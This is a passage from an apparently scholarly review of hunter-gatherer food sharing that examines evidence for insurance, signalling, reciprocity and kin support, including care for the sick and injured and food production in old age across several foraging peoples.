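The Meriam, who live on islands in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea, are another difficult case for the insurance explanation. *A Friend in Need is a Friend Indeed* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2018) cites *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2002) as evidence that the people who share most do not necessarily get more in return. Meriam men also fish for large prey in ways that bring in less food per hour, and less reliably, than the alternatives. Insurance can make an erratic catch bearable, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer one that is also smaller on average, whereas a wish to show off does. Gurven cautions, however, that we can learn little about how the Meriam share yams, bananas or chickens from evidence about turtle meat.

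Elsewhere the evidence for signalling is weaker. Researchers usually apply the theory to men seeking mates, but Hiwi and Ache women give away as much as men do when the packages of food are the same size. Ache women deliberately collect more than their families can eat and share the rest. People in many societies also complain when others fail to repay them, which would be odd if they gave only to be seen giving.

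Jaeggi and Gurven describe interviews in which researchers asked Ache and Hadza men to choose between two imaginary foraging groups, one with better hunters but few unmarried women and one with poor hunters but many unmarried women. Most chose the better hunters. The only Ache men who chose the other group were unmarried, or were older and had no dependent children. So the wish to attract women may explain why some men hunt, but not why most do.

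### When people ask for food

The Hadza share meat through what anthropologists call demand sharing, in which people ask for food or take it, and whoever has it can hardly refuse. Anyone can claim a share whether or not they have contributed, which seems unlike insurance. But a demand can also be a way to collect on an earlier gift, and even in Maasai need-based giving the recipient has to ask.

*Reciprocity on Demand* (Schnegg 2015) describes food sharing in and around Fransfontein, a poor community in northwestern Namibia. People there live from livestock, wages and pensions rather than foraging, and much of what they share is sugar, tea and milk. When asked to whom one must give food, they usually answered, "To everyone." A child sent to a neighbour for sugar says neither please nor thank you. People carry their shopping home in dark plastic bags so that nobody will see it and ask for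 some.

Schnegg's team recorded transfers among 62 households for ten days. Of the pairs that shared anything, 44 percent gave in both directions. To see how often this would happen by chance, Schnegg randomly rearranged the network 10,000 times without changing how many households each one gave to or received from. The real network had 55 two-way pairs, while the random ones averaged about seven.

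Part of this difference arises because people mostly ask their neighbours, while the random networks did not account for distance. The rest may come from cases like that of Olga, a woman in her sixties. She gave her neighbour Sarah a good piece of goat and later sent a child to ask for sugar. Sarah gave some once and then said she had none, although Olga could see her cooking for visitors. Olga stopped asking and decided to refuse Sarah's future requests. Olga and another neighbour, Fiona, regularly gave each other food.

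Sarah had started to lose the share she got from Olga, but not what she got from others, and nobody was keeping accounts. A rule that everyone must give to everyone can therefore work much like the insurer's rule against people who never pay in. However, Schnegg couldn't measure how much food people gave each other or check how many of the pairs were relatives.

### Who gets the rice?

Observers often can't tell whether people who share food give it freely or give in to demands. Experiments among the Agta separated the two. Smith and his colleagues showed each of 290 adults photographs of up to ten campmates and used tokens each worth 125 grams of rice, or about one meal. In one game, the player could keep each token or give it to someone in a photograph. In the other, the campmates started with one or two tokens each, and the player could take them. The players chose in private, and everyone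 later received the rice they had kept or been given in the giving game.

People kept an average of 63 percent of their rice in the giving game, but camp averages ranged from 27 to 100 percent. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* compares 11 of the camps and predicts that people in a camp whose members never changed would give away 68 percentage points more of their rice than people in a camp whose members had all been replaced. This makes sense if people give because they expect to meet again, although the more stable camps were also closer to town.

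The same people followed different rules in the two games. When giving, they favoured people who gave to them, and the odds that they would choose a close relative were almost four times the odds for an unrelated campmate. When taking, they mostly chose people who had two tokens, and neither kinship nor reciprocity mattered. Which theory best describes a camp may therefore depend on who controls the food, since sharing looks like reciprocity and help for relatives when the person with the food decides, and like scrounging when the person who wants it decides.

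Smith and colleagues then used the giving game to test whether people reward generosity. Campmates who kept more for themselves were more likely to receive rice from others, and so were people in need. The researchers judged need by age, number of dependent children and whether a person had rice at home. Givers favoured people in need about as strongly among non-relatives as among relatives. When the researchers asked for reasons, people cited family ties in over 40 percent of answers, need in about a quarter and reciprocity in only about a tenth.

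An insurer wouldn't favour people who pay in less. Some of those people probably kept their rice because they needed it, and the other players may have known this. The game also used a one-off windfall, so it couldn't show how the Agta treat someone who refuses to share month after month.

Smith and colleagues suggest that helping the needy may benefit the giver in the long run, when the roles are reversed. This reasoning fits a young family that has run out of rice. But most of the effect of need in the experiment came from giving to older people. When the researchers left age out of their measure of need, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. People growing weaker with age are the least likely to swap roles with those who now feed them. Others may give them rice in return for what they gave in the past, or simply because they are old.

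### Can a pool work without excluding anyone?

Computer models show that pooling food can protect people even when no one checks who contributes. In *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, Plana, Pérez and Abeliuk (2023) simulated camps in which only a few members hunt. Whoever receives food eats one portion and passes the rest to a randomly chosen contact, and anyone who goes too long without eating dies. The researchers searched for the networks that best reduced both starvation and inequality. When food was scarce and uncertain, these networks tended to be close-knit groups around the hunters.

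Most people in the simulated camps never produce anything but still eat. Plana and colleagues cite field studies that similarly found that people in need tend to receive more and that people who don't reciprocate still get shares. But their model doesn't explain this generosity, because the simulated hunters are programmed to pass food on and can't decide to keep it.

Another simulation does let people refuse to help. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* reports that refusing always left people worse off in the long run, and that the harm was greater when the sharing partnership was larger. This gives a self-interested person some reason to feed others without keeping accounts.

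### Why people share

Even a clear answer from the givers might not settle why sharing exists. In recent interviews in the Congo Basin, which *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports, BaYaka foragers said that their ancestors shared with the neighbouring Bandongo for love or joy. A Bandongo man said that his people gave fish because the BaYaka gave them meat. Both can be true. People may feel affection for partners who have been good to them, and groups that encourage this feeling may survive more bad seasons. (Fish for meat is mainly trade, though, since each side regularly has what the other lacks.)

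Another recent study, *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, found that BaYaka who tell many people where to find food also hear about it from many people. The paper attributes this to reciprocity, but it could also mean that some people talk more than others.

The insurance explanation best fits how the Hiwi share meat and fish, because the supply is erratic and families that give more get more back. It fits sharing on the Ache reservation less well, since people there repay gifts of dependable foods more clearly than gifts of risky ones. On the Ache's forest treks, sharing removes more risk than almost anywhere else, but Gurven and Hill report no link between the meat one family gives another and the meat it gets back.

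People on a trek may instead contribute by working, which entitles them to eat from whatever the band kills. That would still be insurance, but it would not show up in comparisons between pairs of families. Ache bands say this is their rule, though scrounging would produce the same pattern as long as everyone kept hunting.

Productive Ache families on the reservation also give more food than they get, while the reverse is true of less productive families. Gurven suggests that the extra food is like a health insurance premium, and that the productive families will get enough in return when they are in trouble. But they could equally be subsidizing the others. Records of healthy people sharing food can't show which is true, because the difference appears only when a good hunter can no longer hunt.

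## Who feeds foragers while they are sick or injured?

Giving away extra food as a kind of health insurance premium makes sense only if illness and injury are fairly common and other people feed the giver when he is too sick or injured to forage. Researchers have much better evidence of how often foragers are in that condition than of who feeds them during it.

### How often are foragers laid up?

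The most detailed record comes from the Shiwiar. In two villages in the mid-1990s, Sugiyama recorded people's scars and healed fractures and asked what had caused each one. He counted 678 injuries and illnesses in 40 people aged from three to fifty. Cuts were the most common, followed by infections. Vampire bats caused 98 of the 456 that people had suffered before they became parents, and machetes caused 75. The total is probably too low, because older people had so many scars that he could record only the worst and the most recent.

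In one village, Sugiyama asked 17 people how long each illness or injury had kept them from leaving the house to forage or garden, and he checked their answers with neighbours. Of 215 incidents, 86 had disabled someone for at least a day, 66 for at least a week and 28 for about a month or more. Sixteen of the 17 people had been disabled for at least a week at some point. Eight snakebites disabled their victims for a combined 502 days, including a year for one person, who still limps, and six months for another. Sugiyama and Chacon found that venomous snakes had bitten 13 of 24 Shiwiar adults at least once.

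In *Patterns of Shiwiar Health Insults*, Sugiyama (2004) assumes that anyone who couldn't get food for about thirty days would have died if others hadn't fed them. By that standard, 11 of the 17 people would have died before he met them, nine of them before having children. People in the sample had 54 children, 46 of them born after a parent had survived such an episode. Sugiyama concludes from these data that feeding the sick and injured lowers the death rate among the young.

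It probably does, but this is not yet evidence of insurance between families. A sick child's parents would have been feeding the child anyway. Shiwiar women also plant bigger gardens than their households need, so a woman could feed a bedridden husband on manioc for weeks without asking anyone for help, though he might go without meat. The sample also leaves out any Shiwiar who died because nobody fed them.

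Other studies measure how many days people lose to illness and injury. Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) report in *It's a Wonderful Life* that Ache adults on the reservation were sick on about 6.5 percent of days over three months. Stieglitz and colleagues report in *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* that the Tsimane are incapacitated on about 10 percent of days, and that three-quarters of adults said illness or injury had put them in bed at least once in the previous three months. The Machiguenga, another people who forage and garden, lose three weeks of work per person per year to cuts from a bamboo-like cane alone.

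| People | What researchers counted | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| Yora, everyone | Sickness or injury that interfered with foraging | About 5% |
| Yora, male heads of household | Sickness or injury | 10% |
| Ache adults | Sickness | 6.5% |
| Tsimane | Incapacity | About 10% |
| Efe men and women | Any complaint of an ailment | 21–22% |

Published figures for Yora men differ, though all come from the same chapter by Sugiyama and Chacon. Gurven and colleagues give 8 percent for adult men, Stieglitz and colleagues give 11 percent for men, and Sugiyama's own later summary gives 10 percent for male heads of household. Some adult men don't head a household, which may explain part of the difference. The table uses Sugiyama's figures because he did the fieldwork.

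The Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa appear much less healthy than the others, but their figure includes any complaint, even one that may not keep a man from hunting, such as a thorn in his foot. Almost two-thirds of their ailments were injuries or similar problems, such as sores on the soles of the feet. Robert Bailey, the anthropologist who collected the data, thought a man with this many ailments would call in sick about one day a week if he had a job in Bailey's own country.

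A hunter who misses 10 percent of days loses about 36 days a year. Suppose ten such hunters have unrelated illnesses. On average, one of them is out of action each day, and three or more are out on only about 7 percent of days. Short illnesses are therefore a good risk to insure, because the others can cover the loss fairly easily unless an infection is going round, and any of them might need the same help later.

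A long injury to one important hunter is harder for the others to make up for. Sugiyama calculates that if an average Yora hunter were laid up for a long time, people in the village would get 18 percent less protein on average, or 37 percent less if he were the best hunter. His neighbours would have to feed him when they had less meat themselves, but they would also have a strong reason to want him to recover.

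### Broken backs among the Tsimane

Some injuries end a man's hunting permanently. Stieglitz and colleagues used CT scans to look for fractures in the vertebrae behind the chest in 493 Tsimane aged 40 and over. They found at least one in 36 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women, although most were mild. Of the men with a fracture, 38 percent had given up hunting completely, compared with 13 percent of the men without one. Among men in their fifties, 33 percent of those with a fracture had given it up, compared with 4 percent of those without.

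To estimate the loss, the researchers multiplied the average amount of game that Tsimane men bring in at each age by the chance that a man with or without a fracture was still hunting. The loss peaked at age 61, when a man with a fracture could expect to produce 526 calories of game a day and a man without one 1,007. The difference of 481 calories is 19 percent of what a Tsimane man of that age eats in a day. Men who also had weak bones did worse. Between the ages of 40 and 74, they produced an average of 397 fewer calories a day than men with neither problem. For a 40-year-old, the expected loss over the rest of his life was almost 1.9 million calories, or 22 percent of his future hunting.

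These estimated losses may be too low, because the calculation assumes that men who kept hunting with a fracture caught as much as anyone else. They could also be too high, since the scans can't show when a bone broke, and some men may have stopped hunting for other reasons. But men with fractures had mostly stopped hunting at younger ages and were more likely to give their hips as the reason, which suggests that they broke the bone before they stopped.

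A man who can't hunt may still be able to get food in other ways. To replace the lost game at age 61, he would have to fish for about 76 minutes a day on top of the usual 49. That is a lot for someone with a bad back, but he could make up part of the loss by fishing more or by doing lighter work in the gardens. Women with fractures were not clearly more likely than other women to have given up weaving. An injury like this is permanent, but the person may still produce as much as they eat, in which case they are not in chronic need.

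Losses peak at about the age when Tsimane adults have the most children and grandchildren depending on them, so a whole family may need more food from others when its older hunter has less to give in return.

### The Banker's Paradox

People often complain that banks lend only to those who don't need the money. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) argue that our ancestors faced the same problem when they needed each other's help. A forager with an infected leg needs food more than anyone else in camp but is also the least likely to repay it. A neighbour with limited time and food who cared only about being repaid would do better to help somebody healthy. If natural selection had shaped people to choose partners this way, they would desert each other when they most needed help.

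Someone in trouble can still be a good risk to help. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of holding out a branch to a drowning person. This takes very little effort, the person values it enormously, and a minute later they can return favours as well as before. They may even be a better investment than someone who is safe. Nursing a patient through months of a dangerous disease takes far more time and effort, and may fail. If the patient dies or never recovers their abilities, the helper gets nothing back, and Tooby and Cosmides expect this reasoning to produce "hardhearted abandonment" in some cases.

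Their answer to the paradox is that people can protect themselves by becoming hard to replace. Suppose a woman has two sick neighbours, a hunter who often gives her meat and the only person in camp who can set a broken bone. If the hunter dies, other men will still bring in meat, but if the bonesetter dies, nobody will be able to help when her son breaks his arm. She therefore has more reason to save the bonesetter, even if the hunter's gifts were worth more in total.

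If this has been true for long enough, people should want others to value them for something unusual. They should develop skills their companions lack, prefer groups where those skills are scarce, and resent newcomers with the same skills. They could also take up dangerous work, such as hunting large animals, because others would look after them if they were hurt.

A small stake in someone's survival can also grow. If I would be worse off without you, I will try to keep you alive. This makes me valuable to you, so you have a reason to keep me alive too, which makes you still more valuable to me. Tooby and Cosmides think close friendships may develop like this, without either friend keeping count of favours. Such a friend is hard to tell from a fair-weather one, since both behave well when nothing is wrong. This may be why people remember for so long who helped them in a crisis.

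This theory concerns which motives natural selection would favour, and it does not require people to calculate anything. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments on the traits they predict. The Yora figures show that one hunter can greatly affect everyone else's diet. But food sharing makes most hunters easier to replace, because a pool of ten gives people almost as steady a diet as a pool of eleven. In a large pool, each member therefore gives up little food to feed a sick or injured hunter, but also has less reason to care whether that hunter recovers.

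Whether an injured person remains hard to replace also depends on which abilities the injury takes away. A storyteller with a crushed leg can still tell stories, but a man valued for his hunting can no longer do what made him hard to replace. How much his neighbours stand to gain by supporting him then depends on whether he will be able to hunt again.

### Who brought food to the sick Ache?

Gurven and colleagues studied whether generous people on the Ache reservation at Arroyo Bandera could expect help from their neighbours in times of need. Their paper, *It's a Wonderful Life*, is named after the 1946 film in which neighbours give money to save a generous man from ruin. From January to May 1998, the researchers recorded 380 distributions of food among the reservation's 117 residents. They also asked 50 adults who had given them food the last time an injury had kept them in bed.

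Eleven people said they had no such episode recently, and the other 39 each described one. About three-fifths of these episodes were illnesses such as fevers and stomach pains, a quarter were injuries, and the rest were births. The median episode lasted 3.5 days. On average, a patient received 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people, 1.7 of whom were from outside the patient's immediate family. Meat made up 29 percent of the items but about 10 percent of the ordinary diet by weight, so people may have brought the sick better food than usual.

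The researchers then divided the patients by how much food they produced and what share of it they gave away. "High producers" were the top quarter, and people counted as generous if they gave away more than the median share, which was 87 percent. The median is apparently this high because it includes food that people gave to their own spouses and children.

| | Generous | Less generous |
|---|---|---|
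| High producers | 7 people, who kept 5% and gave away 69 kg | 3 people, who kept 15% and gave away 43 kg |
| Everyone else | 12 people, who kept 6% and gave away 10 kg | 17 people, who kept 31% and gave away 4 kg |

Generous people received more food, including more meat, from more donors while sick or injured. High production on its own made little difference. The generous low producers received more help than the three less generous high producers, even though the high producers had given away about four times as much food.

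This finding is odd if Ache sharing works as insurance. Someone who wants to be repaid should care how many kilograms a partner can provide, and Sugiyama and Chacon had predicted that the best hunters would get the most help. Gurven and colleagues suggest that people were responding to fairness, since a poor hunter who gives away nearly everything makes a bigger sacrifice than a good hunter who gives more but also keeps more. Insurance could also explain it. A person can't do much about a low catch but can decide how much of it to share, so the Ache may be rewarding generosity much as the Hiwi seem to reward time spent foraging.

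But the comparison depends on three people. They may have needed less help because their families had more food at home. The effect was also smaller when Gurven and colleagues measured generosity by how much of its food a family gave to other families, the kind of giving that matters most for insurance.

A more basic problem is that the study doesn't compare the food people received when sick with what the same people received when well. Generous Ache might get more from their neighbours all the time, in which case the gifts they remembered receiving while sick could have been ordinary sharing. They might also have more relatives nearby to give to and receive from, and the comparison did not adjust for kinship. Gurven and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people are generous because they expect to be ill, but they found no sign that people who fell sick during the study had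 changed how much they shared.

Another weakness is that the data rely on people's memory. Half the episodes had happened within the previous month, but one was 14 years old. People are likely to remember a neighbour who brought a leg of peccary and forget one who brought manioc. They were also counting items, which could be any size.

### Two very long illnesses

Ache patients who had been sick longer tended to have more donors, but only because of two people, one sick for two months and the other for four years. Both counted as generous, and both had received food from nine people. When Gurven and colleagues left them out, generous people still did better than others, but by less. They kept the two in the main results because nobody knew how a stingy person would have fared during such a long illness.

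These two cases also affect the comparison by age and sex. Men under 35 had the most donors, 3.4 on average, and women over 35 had the fewest, 1.7. Gurven and colleagues connect this with the higher status of young men on Ache reservations. But the published averages and margins of error make sense only if both long-term patients were men under 35. The other young men would then have averaged about two donors each, roughly the same as young women and slightly fewer than older men.

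Older women would still come last, though not by much, and there were probably only six of them. The published table lists twelve, but its averages add up only if some of the group sizes have been swapped. Older women also received the fewest items of food, though men over 35 got less meat.

If the gap is real, it would be a reason to doubt that insurance will look after the old. A sick woman of sixty may have spent forty years giving food away. People who help the sick to repay past gifts would treat her at least as well as a young man with a fever, while people who help in order to receive meat later would favour the young man. Six women's memories of one illness each are not enough evidence to determine which motive the Ache act on.

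### How much help is that?

For someone in bed for three or four days, 3.3 items is about one a day. Arroyo Bandera had 24 households, so on average more than twenty of them gave a patient nothing. This modest help suggests that the patient's own household provided most of the food. The same is probably true of the Tsimane. Stieglitz and colleagues describe food sharing as widespread within Tsimane extended families but limited between them, and say that who gives to whom depends largely on kinship and need. Much of the apparent insurance within a village may be relatives looking after each other, with a few neighbours helping out.

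Still, gifts during short illnesses may be small because those illnesses are not very serious. A person with a three-day fever and a healthy spouse doesn't need nine donors, and the two long-term patients got help from many more people. A better test would be how much help people get when they are in real danger, but the Ache interviews include too few such cases.

Gurven and colleagues used a simulation to study how much help people must get when sick for a lifetime of generosity to benefit them overall. Ten of the twenty simulated people produce ten units of food per period, and the other ten produce five. Each group has five generous people, who give away 75 percent of their food, and five stingy people, who give away 25 percent. Everyone receives a portion of what others give away, but only generous people get extra food when they are ill. Each healthy generous person gives them a fixed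 amount, each stingy high producer gives half as much, and stingy low producers give nothing.

When people had a 30 percent chance of being ill in any period, they benefited from being generous if the fixed gift was one unit. When the chance was 20 or 10 percent, they benefited if the gift was two units, a fifth of what a high producer makes and two-fifths of what a low producer makes. With a 10 percent chance and a gift of one unit, a stingy high producer ended up more than twice as well off as a generous one.

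The Ache seem closer to the unfavourable end of this range. They were sick on 6.5 percent of days, and a patient typically got food from two or three people, not from nearly everyone who was healthy and generous. The comparison is rough because a period in the simulation need not be a day, but it still makes it unlikely that food during illness is the only reward for giving away so much. Gurven and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether this help makes up for what people give away. They expect generous people to gain in other ways too, such as getting food back when they are healthy, having more say in group decisions, or having neighbours who are kinder to their children.

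### Days, weeks and years

Insurance explains help during a short illness quite well, since nearly everyone needs such help at some point and it is a small burden on the givers. The Ache results fit this explanation but are too weak to rule out ordinary sharing and help from relatives. Support through a month in bed is harder to assess, because Sugiyama's data show that many Shiwiar survived being bedridden that long, but not who fed them.

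Gurven and colleagues note that, under their model, help is unlikely when it can't do much for the patient's condition, as in a terminal illness, however generous the patient has been. Nine people gave food to the Ache man who was sick for four years, but this may not contradict the model. He was probably under 35 and had a record of generosity, so his neighbours may have had reason to hope for a return. The study does not report how often they came or whether they expected him to recover.

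## Do older foragers produce more than they eat?

An old person may still be feeding others. More than 15 percent of hunter-gatherers live to 70, according to *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000). A 65-year-old needs a subsidy if they eat more food than they bring in, and researchers have estimated both amounts for several peoples.

### Measuring food over a lifetime

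Kaplan and colleagues used records from the Ache, the Hiwi and the Hadza. Fieldworkers among the Ache and Hiwi weighed the food each person brought in. To get the average for a group such as women in their fifties, the researchers added up everything those women produced and divided it by the number of days they had observed them. For Hadza women and children, the researchers had to estimate production from how long people foraged and how fast they gathered at a sample of places.

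Consumption is harder to measure in a camp where everyone shares. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that people ate whatever their group produced, divided in proportion to appetite, with a young adult counted as 1 and the youngest children as 0.3. If a camp with the appetite of ten young adults produces 24,000 calories a day, the method assigns 2,400 to each young adult and 720 to each of the youngest children. Any error in estimating production therefore leads to an error in estimating consumption. By this method, the average Hadza, children included, ate about 3,400 calories a day, 26 percent more than the average Ache, although the Hadza are smaller. Kaplan and colleagues thought the Hadza figure might be unrealistically high.

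In *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, Hagen (2026) instead estimated people's calorie needs from their age, sex and body size. By this method, a woman in a hunter-gatherer group needs about 2,000 calories a day and a man about 2,600. These needs change little between 20 and 60 and then fall, so an old person can produce somewhat less than a young one and still meet their own needs.

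### From deficit to surplus and back

In all three groups, children produced less than they ate until at least their mid-teens. By 15 they had eaten over a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives but produced less than 5 percent of what they could expect to produce. The deficit can last longer for people with children of their own. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* reports that !Kung families typically still help to feed mothers in their mid-twenties.

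Later research suggests that these curves understate how much food children produce. When researchers followed Hadza children and counted what they ate while out foraging, the children often got more calories in a day than an adult needs. The curves could also understate how much old people produce if they eat as they gather.

Men's production rose until midlife in all three groups, and women's kept rising for longer among the Hadza and Hiwi. But men usually produced a much larger surplus. In ten hunter-gatherer societies, men produced 68 percent of all calories and 97 percent of the surplus left after producers had fed themselves, according to figures in *Reproduction and production in a social context*. If a typical woman produces only about as much as she eats, even a small decline makes her a net consumer, whereas a good hunter can still feed others after his catch falls by half.

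Researchers know only roughly at what age people become net consumers. The Hadza figures can't show when old people stop producing a surplus, because Kaplan and colleagues had only one average for all men and one for all women past childbearing. Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, conclude from sparse data that production falls steeply when hunter-gatherers are in their sixties, and when people who also keep gardens are in their seventies. Many garden tasks take less strength and agility than foraging.

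The best data on old age come from the Tsimane. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017), most remaining forager populations are too small for good research on older adults, but the Tsimane number about 16,000. From their late twenties through their sixties, they produce on average much more food than they eat.

Older foragers can produce a surplus on average even if some of them produce less than they eat. Suppose eight men of 65 each bring in 4,000 calories a day, and two others bring in nothing and depend entirely on other people for food. The average for the ten is 3,200 calories, which is well above what a man eats.

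### Skill makes up for lost strength

Ache men are strongest at about 24, but they become much better hunters after that. Walker, Hill and colleagues (2002), in *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of Eastern Paraguay*, found that men's average hourly catch rose from 0.3 kilograms of meat at age 24 to 0.7 at about 40. The catch peaked at around age 37 in the early 1980s and 42 in the later records.

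Walker and colleagues looked separately at finding animals and killing them. Men found the most armadillos at about age 38 and the most monkeys at about age 49. Larger men were no more likely to kill an animal once they had found it, which suggests that skill mattered more than strength. Monkeys are especially hard to hunt because a hunter has to guess where they will flee and get a clear shot through thick forest without hitting another hunter.

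The researchers also paid eleven inexperienced men and boys to hunt and keep notebooks. Adjusted for age and strength, their rate of finding game was about half that of the hunters whom researchers followed. After more than a year they had not measurably improved, though they had averaged only 54 days of hunting each. Hagen cites a much larger set of records, covering more than 1,800 people in 40 places, in which the peak comes earlier, in the early thirties, and the curve is flatter through the rest of adulthood.

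Few of the Ache hunters were old, so the decline in hunting success at older ages is less certain than the earlier rise. Some men still hunted well in their fifties. Walker and colleagues think part of the fall in older men's catch comes from the men spending more time on honey, fruit, insect larvae and palm products. An older man can therefore bring home less meat per hour without becoming much less useful.

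Two Ache men with mental disabilities had made a similar adjustment. The more severely affected man killed only armadillos, pacas, lizards and coatis, which hunters can catch by hand. The other sometimes shot monkeys, but armadillos made up 79 percent of his catch, compared with 60 percent for other hunters. Someone with a lasting disability may therefore still be able to produce at least part of what they eat.

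### Whom do older Tsimane feed?

In *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* (2015), Hooper, Gurven and colleagues studied who gets the surplus food among 1,254 Tsimane in eight communities, over an average of 14 months. About twice a week, interviewers asked each family what its members had produced in the past two days and who had eaten it. The table shows the calories given per day, minus those the recipients gave back.

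| Givers and recipients | Average over all ages | Peak | When the giver is in their seventies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers to children | 177 | 1,042, in their thirties | The children give more |
| Fathers to children | 1,107 | 1,737, in their thirties | About even |
| Grandmothers to grandchildren | 117 | 176, in their forties | Too little to distinguish from zero |
| Grandfathers to grandchildren | 223 | 337, in their sixties | Grandfathers still give more |

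Mothers in their late sixties and seventies received about 474 calories a day from their adult children and gave about 50 to their grandchildren. At that rate, the children would need 22 years to return what their mother gave them in her thirties alone. The figures leave out breastfeeding and cooking, so they understate what women contribute. Grandparents gave young grandchildren more food when a parent was absent, but they also gave them food when both parents lived in the same community.

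Hooper and colleagues then tested whether need or kinship explained gifts between families. They defined a family's need as the food it ate minus the food it produced. Need alone had no clear effect, but among relatives food went from families with more to families with less, and this effect was stronger between closer relatives. In the more cautious version of the analysis, the older family's surplus had a standardized effect of 0.64 on its gifts to a grown child's family, 0.17 on gifts to a younger sibling's family and less than 0.01 on gifts to an unrelated family. When older parents still had many children at home, their grown children tended to feed them instead.

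This study provides little evidence about insurance, because two families that took turns feeding each other would show a net gift of about zero over 14 months. The net gifts it does find are long-lasting and mostly one-way, and among the Tsimane they go mainly to relatives. Parents, children and siblings help a family through years when its workers can't produce enough food for everyone, while friends and neighbours may help during a bad week.

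Hooper and colleagues note, however, that young Ache families seem to produce a surplus, while families with parents in their forties and fifties run a deficit. They suggest this may be because Ache women have fewer children early in life, or because older Ache produce less than older Tsimane. We therefore can't assume that older families everywhere support younger ones.

### The grandmother hypothesis

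Women commonly live for decades after their last birth, which is rare among mammals. Hawkes and colleagues proposed an explanation based partly on their observations of the Hadza. A mother's foraging usually supported her children, but when she had a newborn, the children's grandmother fed the ones who were already weaned. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes the original Hadza sample as small.

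Tubers are central to this explanation because small children lack the size and strength to dig them up, while adults can get a high and reliable return. If a grandmother digs tubers for a weaned child, the mother can have her next baby sooner. Women who age slightly more slowly can help for longer and so leave more descendants. Over many generations, natural selection would then favour longer lives.

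Critics doubt that grandmothers produce enough food. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* calls the Hadza production figures implausibly high and notes that Ache and Hiwi grandmothers produce little surplus compared with men. It acknowledges that grandmothers may have been more important earlier in human evolution, when children had smaller brains and needed less help. Among the Tsimane, grandfathers give grandchildren nearly twice as much food as grandmothers do.

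Many mothers also have no grandmother nearby to help. Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025), in *Demography of grandmothering*, cite an earlier finding that only about 10 percent of Ache and Hiwi women in their thirties lived with their mothers. Of the 78 Agta children under six in their own study, 32 percent lived in the same camp as their maternal grandmother. Children under two got 3 percent of their care from their maternal grandmother and 0.3 percent from their paternal grandmother.

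Agta women have their last child at about 41, and that child remains dependent until the mother is about 52. Page and colleagues think poor health and death become much more likely from about 59. The average woman therefore has only about seven years in which she is fairly healthy and has no dependent children. By then she may have six or seven grandchildren competing for her attention.

Page and colleagues measured childcare, such as holding and washing a child, but not how much food grandmothers gathered. The grandmothers who did help tended to do the more demanding work. The Agta evidence is a good reason to doubt that mothers everywhere rely on grandmothers, but it doesn't show that a grandmother living nearby is a burden.

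### What an older person's food is worth

Davison and Gurven used a mathematical model to estimate how much older people's food could favour longer lives. Members of a group pool what they produce, and everyone receives the same fraction of what they need. If E is the group's total production divided by its total need, hunger changes births and deaths by a factor

Z = E(γ + 1) / (E + γ)

The model multiplies birth rates by Z and divides death rates by it. The number γ controls how quickly moderate hunger does harm. With γ at 0.3, a group that is 20 percent short of food has a Z of about 0.95, so birth rates fall by about 5 percent and death rates rise by about 6 percent. When E is 1, everyone has enough, and extra food doesn't change either rate.

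Davison and Gurven calculated how much the group's growth depended on food from people of each age. They then reduced the benefit to the producer to allow for the producer's average relatedness to the group, r, and a cooperation parameter, k. The parameter k is the chance that people follow the sharing rule, from 0 (nobody shares) to 1 (everyone always shares).

At 50, a hunter-gatherer still has about 24 percent of their lifetime food production ahead of them, compared with 2 percent for a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees feed themselves from about the age of five, produce little surplus and seldom live to old age. In the model, hunter-gatherers over 50 are 11 percent of the population but account for almost a quarter of food sharing's contribution to growth.

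If everyone cooperated perfectly and were as closely related as parent and child, the food a woman produces between the ages of 50 and 80 would be worth as much, in evolutionary terms, as having three to five more children. If average relatedness is 0.2, which is closer to that of real sharing groups, and people cooperate half the time, the food is worth only 0.7 or 0.8 of a child.

These results assume that food is scarce enough that more of it would increase births or reduce deaths. The model also uses only women's production, which probably makes its estimates conservative in midlife, when men bring in more. Most importantly, k is an assumption, and Davison and Gurven leave future work to explain why people would keep following the sharing rule when they could gain by breaking it.

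The model also counts all the food an old woman produces without subtracting what she eats, so it measures what her group would lose if she stopped foraging but kept eating. A woman who brings in 800 calories a day and eats 1,800 therefore makes a positive contribution in the model, although others have to provide the remaining 1,000. The 24 percent figure explains why natural selection might favour long lives, but it doesn't show that people over 50 produce more than they eat.

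### If women went on having children

Hagen used a different simulation to ask what would happen if women kept having children into their fifties. Each simulated couple starts a family when the wife is 20 and has a child every three or four years. The children learn to forage gradually and leave home at 20. Hagen ran 7,776 combinations of assumptions about things like skill, strength and how much adults produce. The table gives averages for births three years apart.

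| Age at last birth | Births per woman | Family's average daily balance, in calories | Wife's age when the family moves into surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.8 | +225 | 36 |
| 38 | 6.1 | −40 | 45 |
| 50 | 8.8 | −332 | 57 |
| 60 | 10.3 | −503 | 68 |

Among the hunter-gatherers Hagen considered, women typically have their last child at about 38. If they stop then, a family's food production and consumption nearly balance, and with births four years apart the average family has a surplus of 148 calories a day. If women went on giving birth until 60, older couples would still be feeding their own children when younger couples needed help.

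Children produce much of the food. In simulated families with births every three years and the last at 38, dependent children produced about two-thirds of what they ate. An older couple may therefore have food to give away partly because their teenagers nearly feed themselves. At the levels of adult production found in eight of the ten peoples Hagen used for comparison, every simulated family needed outside help at some point.

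The simulation fits the idea that older people support younger families, but Hagen did not model who gives food to whom. The surplus could come from grandmothers, grandfathers, young men without children or a common pool. Hunger also has no effect in the simulation, whereas real families could respond to it by working harder or having children further apart, which would make late births less of a burden.

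### What old people know

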